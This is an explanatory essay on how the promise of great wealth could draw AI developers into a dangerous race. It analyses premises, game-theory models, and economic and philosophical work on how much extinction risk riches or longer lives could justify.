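# How the promise of riches from a transformative technology can draw competitors into a dangerous race

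## The argument and what it assumes

A technology that promises great wealth can draw its developers into a race that leaves all of them worse off. If most of the wealth goes to whoever leads, each developer has a reason to hurry, and hurrying may mean accepting a risk of disaster that it would refuse if it had no rivals. Scholars made similar arguments about arms races and overgrazed pastures long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Today the debate is mostly about advanced AI, which might be a transformative technology, meaning one that would change the economy about as much as industrialisation did.

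In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrate the argument with competing AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below it: 10 billion dollars, then 50 billion, 250 billion and 1.25 trillion. If any company reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top one. The passage appears in Transformer's *Book Review*.

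The ladder picture conflates the lure of growing rewards with the pressure of rivalry. A company alone on the ladder would still see its reward grow fivefold at every step, and it might well keep climbing. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce rivalry only when they add that the next rung may bring "fame and riches to whoever takes it first".

### What the companies are building and what could go wrong

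Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company that owned such a system could sell a substitute for most paid labour, which explains why the sums at stake are so large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses "superintelligence" for a more capable system, one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains.

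People in this debate worry most about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts cases in which people passively cede control, which would not require a hostile machine. Researchers use "alignment" to mean the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. In September 2026, Axios quoted an insider who said there was not yet a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Experts disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is.

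A race can also end badly in milder ways. Rivals may together spend more on a prize than it is worth. They may also cause accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a small one, in which OpenAI researchers training the early language model GPT-2 mistakenly reversed a plus and a minus and, while they slept, produced a model that wrote the most offensive text it could. The paper reserves "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of a tenth of the world's population, from which humanity could still recover, and "existential" for harm from which it could never recover, including extinction. How much one has to assume depends on how bad an outcome one has in mind. Companies can waste money in a race without endangering anybody, but the claim that a race could kill everyone needs all six of the premises below.

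### Six premises

The argument assumes that the reward is huge and that it grows with each advance in capability, so that companies are never comfortable stopping. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that the trillions of dollars at stake are the "trap", as Quartz reported. If rewards levelled off instead, a company could stop at a safe level and give up little. It is less clear that the total size of the reward matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's, until a disaster ends the profits of both. Doubling every profit in this model would not change either firm's choices, because each would have twice as much to lose as well as twice as much to gain. The temptation to advance depends on how steeply profit rises with capability.

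A very large total payoff need not make anyone hurry to be first. Suppose five companies would each end up with a fifth of the market, whatever order they arrived in. Each might still want its money sooner, but none would gain by overtaking another. The race therefore depends on the prize gap, the difference between what the winner gets and what the others get. Grey and Segerie give the usual reasons for expecting a wide gap: whoever arrives first can capture market share, attract the best talent and data, and set the industry's standards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the gain from racing may be smaller than its advocates believe. Roussel and colleagues model two states rather than two companies, with the winner's advantage ranging from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). In their model, the smaller that advantage, the less severe a disaster needs to be for pausing to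 be the better choice. Records of older industries, and experiments in which people compete for unequal prizes, can show whether wide gaps make competitors hurry.

The argument also assumes that speed is dangerous. If it isn't, a race delivers the benefits earlier, and the competitors may be better off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. With no risk of disaster, two players who are always unsafe can expect a total of 68 each, against 59 each for two who are always safe. The experiment then adds a risk of losing the whole total through unsafe play. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, the expected total for two always-unsafe players falls below 59. The game is then a dilemma, because both players would do better if both were safe, but the unsafe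 choice still looks better in every round.

Whether haste is dangerous outside the laboratory depends partly on the rules. Grey and Segerie describe how one company may cut its safety testing to release a product sooner, which puts pressure on the others to do the same. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, predicts that firms will release models even when they know internally that serious harm is probable, and blames winner-take-all competition. Drug companies also compete fiercely to reach the market early, but Grey and Segerie note that they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators demand extensive tests and the courts make failures expensive. Formal models can estimate how much danger haste would add under given assumptions, but the conduct of AI companies is better evidence of whether they actually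 sacrifice safety for speed.

On the ladder, the explosion also kills people who never climbed. If outsiders bear most of the harm, a company that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than the public would. If rivals bear it too, a company cannot make itself safe just by being careful. If the harm fell only on the reckless company, competitors could wait for it to fail, and everyone else could treat the matter as a private gamble. The race might still hurt the competitors, since the players in the experiment just described faced a dilemma even though the risk was private. The argument tends to overlook that even a wholly selfish developer has some reason to be careful, because a loss of control would ruin the developer along with everyone else. Technical research on how AI systems fail and how far the damage could spread bears most directly on the premise that the harm would be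 shared.

The argument also depends on the darkness. If the climbers could see the top rung, they could all stop on the one below it, and each could tell at once whether a rival had gone further. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this uncertainty. Both firms always know how far AI capabilities have outrun a "safety threshold", which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, and this knowledge lets them slow down at the right moment. Real companies have no way to measure that gap. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that climbers who keep going for as long as they are unsure will predictably die. Someone who thinks the danger is many rungs away could draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, since every safe rung brings benefits that a halt would forgo. AI developers' statements about the risk are useful evidence here, mainly because they show how widely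 the developers' guesses differ.

Finally, the argument assumes that if one competitor stops, the others will keep going. If they stopped too, unilateral restraint would be enough and nobody would need a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh find that this depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At middling risk, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. When the risk is high, pacing is the only stable outcome. Under pacing, the leader halts at a chosen distance above the threshold while the follower keeps advancing. Once the two are level, both pause, provided that they are not too far beyond what is safe. A leader's pause does not stop its rival straight away, but it need not let the rival win. The result comes from a model of two firms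 that can watch each other, and it does not establish how risky AI is. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a longer lead before the other responds.

*An easy coordination problem*, a 2026 forum post, also questions this premise, on less mathematical grounds. It asks why the heads of the AI companies, who are rich, powerful and clever, could not approach China's leader and reason or bargain with him, and suggests that they have not tried very hard. It acknowledges that some of them hold borrowed power, which complicates matters. The most relevant evidence is how companies have responded when a rival slowed down or offered to.

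### Two games and a trap

Writers on AI often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two accomplices in separate cells, each of whom may confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran the first experiment with such a game in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners.

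The stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma but works differently. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes the game from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The table uses Skyrms' numbers for both games. "Careful" means staying silent or hunting the deer, and "reckless" means confessing or chasing the hare.

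| What the two players do | First player's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | First player's payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 4 |
| First is careful, second is reckless | 1 | 0 |
| First is reckless, second is careful | 4 | 3 |
| Both are reckless | 2 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who knew for certain that the other would be careful would still gain by being reckless (4 instead of 3). Trust therefore does not help, and only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, can produce care. In the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to be careful will be careful too, but doubt can prevent this. A player who thinks the other is as likely to be reckless as careful can expect an average of 2 from care but a certain 3 from recklessness, and so will choose recklessness. With these numbers, care is the better choice only if the player puts the chance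 that the other will be careful above three in four.

Which game AI developers are playing is disputed and can change with circumstances. Roussel and colleagues find that two states are forced to race when each fears the other's lead more than disaster. The prisoner's dilemma is one form of this race. If the states fear disaster enough, the contest can become one of trust, as in the stag hunt, and if they fear it even more, both pause without needing any assurance. In another case, only the state that is behind keeps racing. Repetition can also change the game. Skyrms shows that a prisoner's dilemma with a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one becomes a stag hunt if the players can punish recklessness by never cooperating again. AI companies do face each other repeatedly as they release new products. But the threat of punishment works only if the players expect more rounds, and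 a decisive victory or a disaster would end the game.

The social trap is a broader idea. *Social Traps* (Platt, 1973) compares it to a fish trap. People start in a direction that rewards them at once and later find that it leads somewhere unpleasant or lethal, with no easy way back. Sometimes the immediate reward leads to later harm, and sometimes one person's reward conflicts with the good of the group. Platt counted the prisoner's dilemma as one kind of social trap, but a person can also fall into one without a rival, as a smoker can.

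Platt also described an auction, invented by Martin Shubik, that shows how competitors can spend more on a contest than the prize is worth. The seller offers a dollar to the highest bidder, but the two highest bidders must both pay what they bid. Someone who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar will lose the 95 cents by stopping, and so bids $1.05, which would cut the loss to 5 cents if the rival gave up. In a trial with play money, the bidding reached four dollars. The bidders are in no danger and understand the rules, but the money they have already committed is enough to keep them bidding. Platt thought the way out was to change the game with a side agreement, for instance by letting one bidder take the dollar early and share the profit.

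### The lure, the race and the mistake

People who say that riches are driving AI companies towards disaster may mean any of three things. The first is a lure, where the reward is so large that the developer thinks it justifies the risk, even without rivals. The second is a race, where the developer accepts the risk only because others will press ahead. The third is a mistake, where the developer believes the danger is smaller than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to the third explanation, and in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book, they say the incentive story has only "a grain of truth".

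*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Below what the paper calls a critical market size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the risk of doom. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race towards it anyway. An outsider who saw only the firms' spending and haste could not tell which situation they were in.

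The three explanations, however, predict different responses to a remedy. Developers caught in a race should welcome a common rule that slows everyone, since it would relieve them of a risk they never wanted. Developers drawn by the riches should resist the rule, because it would stop them from taking a gamble they think is worthwhile. Better evidence of danger should change the behaviour of those who underestimate it, but may do little for those who already believe in the danger and feel unable to stop.

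In practice, these explanations overlap. A company may misjudge its rivals rather than the technology, and in a stag hunt, a false belief that the other side will be reckless is enough to start a race that neither side wanted. It may also overestimate the prize. An executive who says that someone else would build the technology anyway may be describing a real constraint or justifying a choice the company already had a financial reason to make. Considering the ladder with only one company on it helps show how much the money alone could influence that company's choices.

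## How much risk riches could justify without any rival

Suppose that one company is alone on the ladder, on the 10-billion-dollar rung, and that every step carries a 10 per cent chance of the explosion. Each step multiplies the sum by five, so three steps would bring the company to 1.25 trillion dollars. The chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, which makes the expected sum about 911 billion dollars. A company that counted only expected money would therefore climb rather than stay where it is and keep its 10 billion dollars.

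That person would climb at much worse odds. A one-in-five chance of holding 50 billion dollars is worth, on average, exactly 10 billion, so a fivefold reward makes up for any risk below 80 per cent. The calculation is the same at every step, so the climber never has a reason to stop. With a 10 per cent risk per step, the company has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty steps. The expected sum is still higher than ever, because it includes that small chance of owning almost a trillion trillion dollars, far more than the world economy could supply.

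### Why expected money misleads

This arithmetic treats the fiftieth billion as just as useful as the first. Suppose instead that each fivefold increase in wealth adds one unit to the owner's well-being, and that life with 10 billion dollars is worth ten units. A step with a 10 per cent risk of death then offers 0.9 × 11, or 9.9 units, so the owner declines it. With each further step, the owner would accept slightly less risk. An owner who had a worse life to lose, or who valued money more, would take more steps.

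Another defect of staking everything on a bet is that the loser cannot play again. Suppose a gambler with 1,000 dollars may bet once a day on a coin, double or nothing, and calls it correctly 75 per cent of the time. Betting the whole sum every day gives the highest average, about 7,600 dollars after five days, but leaves the gambler penniless in 76 per cent of cases. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out in the 1950s, gives the share to bet if money is to grow fastest over a long run of bets. For double or nothing, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 75 − 25, or 50 per cent. In a typical run of four days, the gambler wins three times and loses once, so betting half each day multiplies the money by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 1.7. Betting everything each day over the same run leaves the gambler with nothing.

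The essayist Scott Alexander applies the rule to whole civilisations. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets on average. Societies lost some of these bets, such as leaded petrol and thalidomide, but recovered and made others. Developing a technology that could destroy the world is different because it stakes everything at once. If humanity tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going badly, it would probably end up rich after some accidents. If it tried ten that each had even odds of killing everyone, its chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 1,024.

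The Kelly rule cannot by itself settle how much risk is justified. It amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of one's wealth, and someone who valued every dollar equally would be right to bet everything. AI developers could also reply that they are making many small bets, since they can release a modest system, see what happens and then build a stronger one. That reply is good only if early systems give warning of what later ones will do. Taken literally, the rule also forbids any chance of total loss, however small the chance or large the gain, and nobody lives that way. Deciding how much risk is tolerable therefore requires putting a value on survival.

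### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

Economists estimate such values from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid a small risk of death. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses them to ask how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. A single planner decides on everybody's behalf, so rivalry plays no part. The planner counts death as zero and measures the well-being of a person who consumes an amount c as

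u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

The number γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the fraction, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being cannot exceed ū, however much consumption grows.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by a proportion g each year, with a yearly chance δ (delta) of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is no greater than g, where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption per person, c. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and less use for additional money. The planner switches the AI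 off once v reaches g/δ.

Jones sets g at 10 per cent and tries a δ of 1 per cent, a figure he admits he made up. The planner then stops when v, which starts at 6, reaches 10. If γ is 1, consumption must grow 55-fold first. That takes 40 years, and by then the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 per cent, so the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of 4 per cent. If γ is 3, the risk is about 2 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent instead, the AI is worth running only while v is below 5, so the planner never switches it on, even if γ is 1.

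In a second version of Jones's model, the planner faces a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or the AI works safely for ever. The table gives the largest risk of extinction the planner would accept. "Longer lives" means that the AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
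|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| Fast (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| Faster (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In the middle row, moving from rapid growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. So even unlimited riches justify a large gamble only for someone who still values more money highly after becoming very rich. Jones finds the top row unappealing as a guide to policy. At a γ of exactly 1, his planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

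Longer lives have a much larger effect, raising the acceptable risk in the middle row from 4.9 to 29 per cent. In this model, extra years of life do not lose value as extra dollars do, and a lower death rate directly offsets the chance of dying in a catastrophe. A planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk if lives stay the same length, but more if they get longer. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, Jones finds that lowering the planner's discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent in the first case and raises it from 30 to 91 per cent in the second. The 91 per cent figure depends on adding up the lives of a vast future population. Jones also offers a simpler case in which the number of births is fixed and the planner counts every year of life equally. Doubling everyone's lifespan would then justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

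Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse than that, so they should accept less risk than his planner does. His model also implies that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich, since extra consumption would do more for them. The founders and main shareholders of AI companies are already among the richest people alive, so extra consumption should tempt them less than almost anyone else. If they knowingly accept a large risk, they probably want something else as well, such as power, fame or a longer life.

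### What a lone developer could gain by waiting

Neither version of Jones's model lets the planner make the AI safer first. A developer with no rival could do that, and the value of life suggests that it should. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight.

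The delay might sacrifice surprisingly little. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable AI and safety research. Rivals appear only as a fixed deadline, which lets the company reach each milestone up to a year late. Gan uses a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed the company would have a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of its AI over 18 months. The company can instead start by devoting all its computing power to safety research, then follow its original development path later. Because its computing power keeps growing in the meantime, that path takes up a smaller share of it, and the company puts the rest into more safety research.

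On pessimistic assumptions about how productive that research is, the risk falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Still, a company that valued its survival and could wait five years would hardly hesitate to make that trade-off, whereas one whose investors wanted revenue within two years might.

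### Longer lives as the prize

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases the case for taking the risk mainly on longer life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years, the highest risk worth taking on this measure would be one in three.

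The 97 per cent comes from counting expected years just as the naive climber counts expected dollars. Bostrom recognises the problem, noting that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His fuller models therefore give less weight to distant years and to years added to an already long life. In the simple choice above, discounting future years by 3 per cent a year cuts the break-even risk from 97 to about 44 per cent. Reducing the value of years added to a long life, at the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, lowers it only to about 93 per cent, although that rate is enough to make someone refuse the coin flip.

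Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk, though some of the people who would have benefited die during the delay. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. A long delay is unnecessary if progress is rapid and nearly useless if it is very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers would learn most from studying the finished system.

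Without a rival, the promise of greater riches would justify little extra risk. Bostrom finds that the best date to launch superintelligence would hardly change if it made life a thousand times better than today's instead of a few times better. The remaining reason to launch sooner is the hope of surviving to enjoy that life. He notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. Some individuals might want to go faster for glory, profit or influence, but he leaves such motives out of the calculation.

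The calculation covers only the interests of people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics objected that living people also care whether their children flourish and whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied that he would not call the paper's narrower perspective correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it was worth working out as one part of a more complicated ethical view. Another commenter asked why he had not given more weight to the chance that ordinary biotechnology would extend lives. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to launch later. This objection weakens his argument considerably, since the risk of launching looks worth taking mainly if people have no other prospect of much longer lives.

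### Gambling with other people's lives

A company that launches a dangerous AI chooses the risk for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses surgery for himself. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this point in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a story about a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström observes that the driver at least asks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

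Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because he hopes AI would save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases, and several companies are releasing models.

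In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Consent is harder to apply to a whole planet than to a patient. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would halt technological progress, because nobody could carry out any project that affected many people. He asks instead for democratic consent from a solid majority of the world's population, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

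A defender of Bostrom could answer that a ban is also imposed on people who have not agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the chance. A majority vote would still expose a minority to a risk it had rejected, or deny it a treatment it wanted. But a narrower version of Häggström's objection still holds. Whatever the right procedure is, a company's own estimate that the gamble is worthwhile cannot replace it, especially when the company expects to collect much of the reward.

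### When others bear the loss

A company may count even less of the harm than the people who run it would like. Suppose the explosion at the first step on the ladder would destroy the company and do a trillion dollars of damage to outsiders, but would not kill anyone. The company has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 40 billion dollars and a 10 per cent chance of losing its 10 billion, so it expects to gain 35 billion. Outsiders expect to lose 100 billion. The company would willingly take the step, even though society as a whole expects to lose 65 billion dollars from it.

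Lawsuits would not make the company more careful in this example. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so the company would pay the first 10 billion of a trillion-dollar bill and then go bankrupt. Investors who hold shares in many companies may also count expected money much as the naive climber does, because losing one company costs each of them little. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. But a firm can pay only for damage it can afford or has insured against, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

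Limited liability would not protect the company's executives and shareholders from a disaster that killed everyone, but concern for their own lives is a weak restraint compared with the total harm. An executive who would accept a 5 per cent chance of death for great wealth or a much longer life would impose the same chance on eight billion other people, an expected loss of 400 million lives. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher one.

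Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model what happens when firms ignore part of the harm. Their model economy has many sectors, and one firm in each decides when to replace an old technology with a new one whose quality grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. Society learns about the danger by waiting. In their numerical example, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8 per cent.

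The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. If the new technology's quality grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because the loss from a short delay is smaller relative to the technology's long-run benefits. If the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the case for waiting would also weaken if society learned about the danger mainly by using the technology.

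Even with no competitor to beat, firms in the model adopt the technology sooner than they should because they count only their own share of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy, and so be among the first to use the technology when it should be among the last. Since rivalry does not cause this early adoption, an agreement among competitors would not prevent it.

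Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on using the new technology, equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores. With the right rate for each sector, firms would adopt the technology exactly when society would want them to. Regulators may not know enough to set so many rates, and a single rate would slow adoption without correcting the order in which firms adopt. In that case, a government could let low-risk sectors choose freely and bar the most dangerous uses until a set date. By then, a long period without a disaster would have made one less likely.

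## Why rivals take risks that neither wants

A developer with no rival can choose how much risk to take, but one with a rival may take a risk that it would much rather avoid. Suppose two equally able firms are developing the same technology, and each must decide whether to be careful or hasty. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first, but a hasty firm beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time. Haste can also cause a disaster that would leave both firms with nothing. The chance of disaster is zero if both are careful, 10 per cent if one is hasty and 15 per cent if both are.

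If the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, two careful firms can each expect 60, the average of the two rewards. If only one firm is hasty, it gets 100 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise, an average of 92. A 10 per cent risk of disaster reduces this to 82.8, while its careful rival can expect only 25.2. If both are hasty, neither gains an advantage, and the risk of disaster rises to 15 per cent, which reduces what each can expect from 60 to 51.

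Haste is therefore the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival does. It brings 82.8 instead of 60 against a careful firm, and 51 instead of 25.2 against a hasty one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms end up with 51 when they could have had 60 by both being careful. The risk in this example comes entirely from rivalry, since a single firm that owned the whole market would be careful. It would collect all 120 anyway, and haste would only add danger.

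The table shows what happens when the rewards change and the chances stay the same.

| Rewards for winner and loser | Both careful | Hasty firm against a careful one | Careful firm against a hasty one | Both hasty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20 | 60 | 82.8 | 25.2 | 51 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 66 and 54 | 60 | 58.3 | 49.7 | 51 | Stag hunt |
| 62 and 58 | 60 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 51 | Care is always best |
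| 1,000 and 200 | 600 | 828 | 252 | 510 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 640 and 560 | 600 | 568.8 | 511.2 | 510 | Care is always best |

The rewards total 120 in each of the first three rows, and only the prize gap shrinks. With rewards of 66 and 54, a firm does better by being careful if it thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that its rival will be careful too. With 62 and 58, winning adds so little that a firm would rather lose to a hasty rival than add to the danger. The dilemma appears once the gap exceeds about 14 per cent of the total. Below about 7 per cent, even a firm that distrusts its rival stays careful.

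The fourth row multiplies both of the original rewards by ten. The firms behave exactly as before, because each has ten times as much to gain by winning and ten times as much to lose in a disaster. In the last row, the total is 1,200 instead of 120, but the gap is still 80. The firms no longer race, because they would be risking a great deal to gain a slightly larger share. Whether they race here depends on the size of the gap compared with what a disaster would destroy.

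### When the size of the fortune matters

This result depends on the disaster wiping out the whole reward. Suppose instead each firm keeps its reward after a disaster but pays a fixed penalty of 60, perhaps the most a court could take from it. With rewards of 66 and 54, the firms are still in a stag hunt, since a firm gets 58.8 by being hasty against a careful rival and 60 if both are careful. If the rewards are ten times larger and the penalty stays at 60, those figures become 642 and 600. The firms are now in a prisoner's dilemma, because the penalty is too small relative to the gap between the two rewards to deter haste. Limited liability can have this effect on a real company, since its possible winnings may grow while the most it can be made to pay stays the same.

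Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a fixed cost of this kind to model two countries. The first country to develop AGI receives A. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If either country speeds up at the expense of safety, both bear a cost c. A country that stays careful while the other speeds up still has a chance x of coming first, where x is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

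(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra reward a country can expect from speeding up alone. If it is smaller than c, the countries are in a stag hunt. If the rewards are 100 and 20 and x is 0.1, the left side is 32, so a cost of 50 is enough to make mutual care stable. If the rewards grow tenfold, to 1,000 and 200, the left side is 320, and a cost of 50 no longer deters either country from speeding up.

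A larger fortune can also attract more competitors. In the original example, two hasty firms share an expected total of 102. If entering the race costs 50, that is enough for two firms but not three. A total of 1,020 would be enough for twenty, provided that the extra entrants did not raise the risk. The winner's and loser's shares also may not grow in proportion. If the total rose from 120 to 1,200 and the loser still got 20, the gap between winner and loser would rise from 80 to 1,160. That wider gap would then drive the race, which may be what people mean when they say that enormous riches cause it.

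### More rivals, more enmity and more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes a race among any number of teams, each of which decides exactly how careful to be. It appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster that ruins everyone with probability 1 − s, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

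A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is in effect the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, as a share of what a disaster would destroy. A team can have a high e without hating its rivals, for example in a market where the loser earns almost nothing.

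They then look for the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

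s = μ / (e × n).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

The formula shows why extra teams are dangerous. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it will probably never face the consequences of its own recklessness, but it gains as much from a small cut in safety as it would with fewer rivals. Enmity adds to the danger because it makes taking victory from a rival more valuable.

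Teams choose differently when they know each other's capabilities. Suppose that the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up and that enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.5, and would prefer that to losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, since the runner-up would then have to abandon all precautions to draw level. At an enmity of 0.5, a safety level of 0.6 is low enough, because the runner-up minds losing less. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions.

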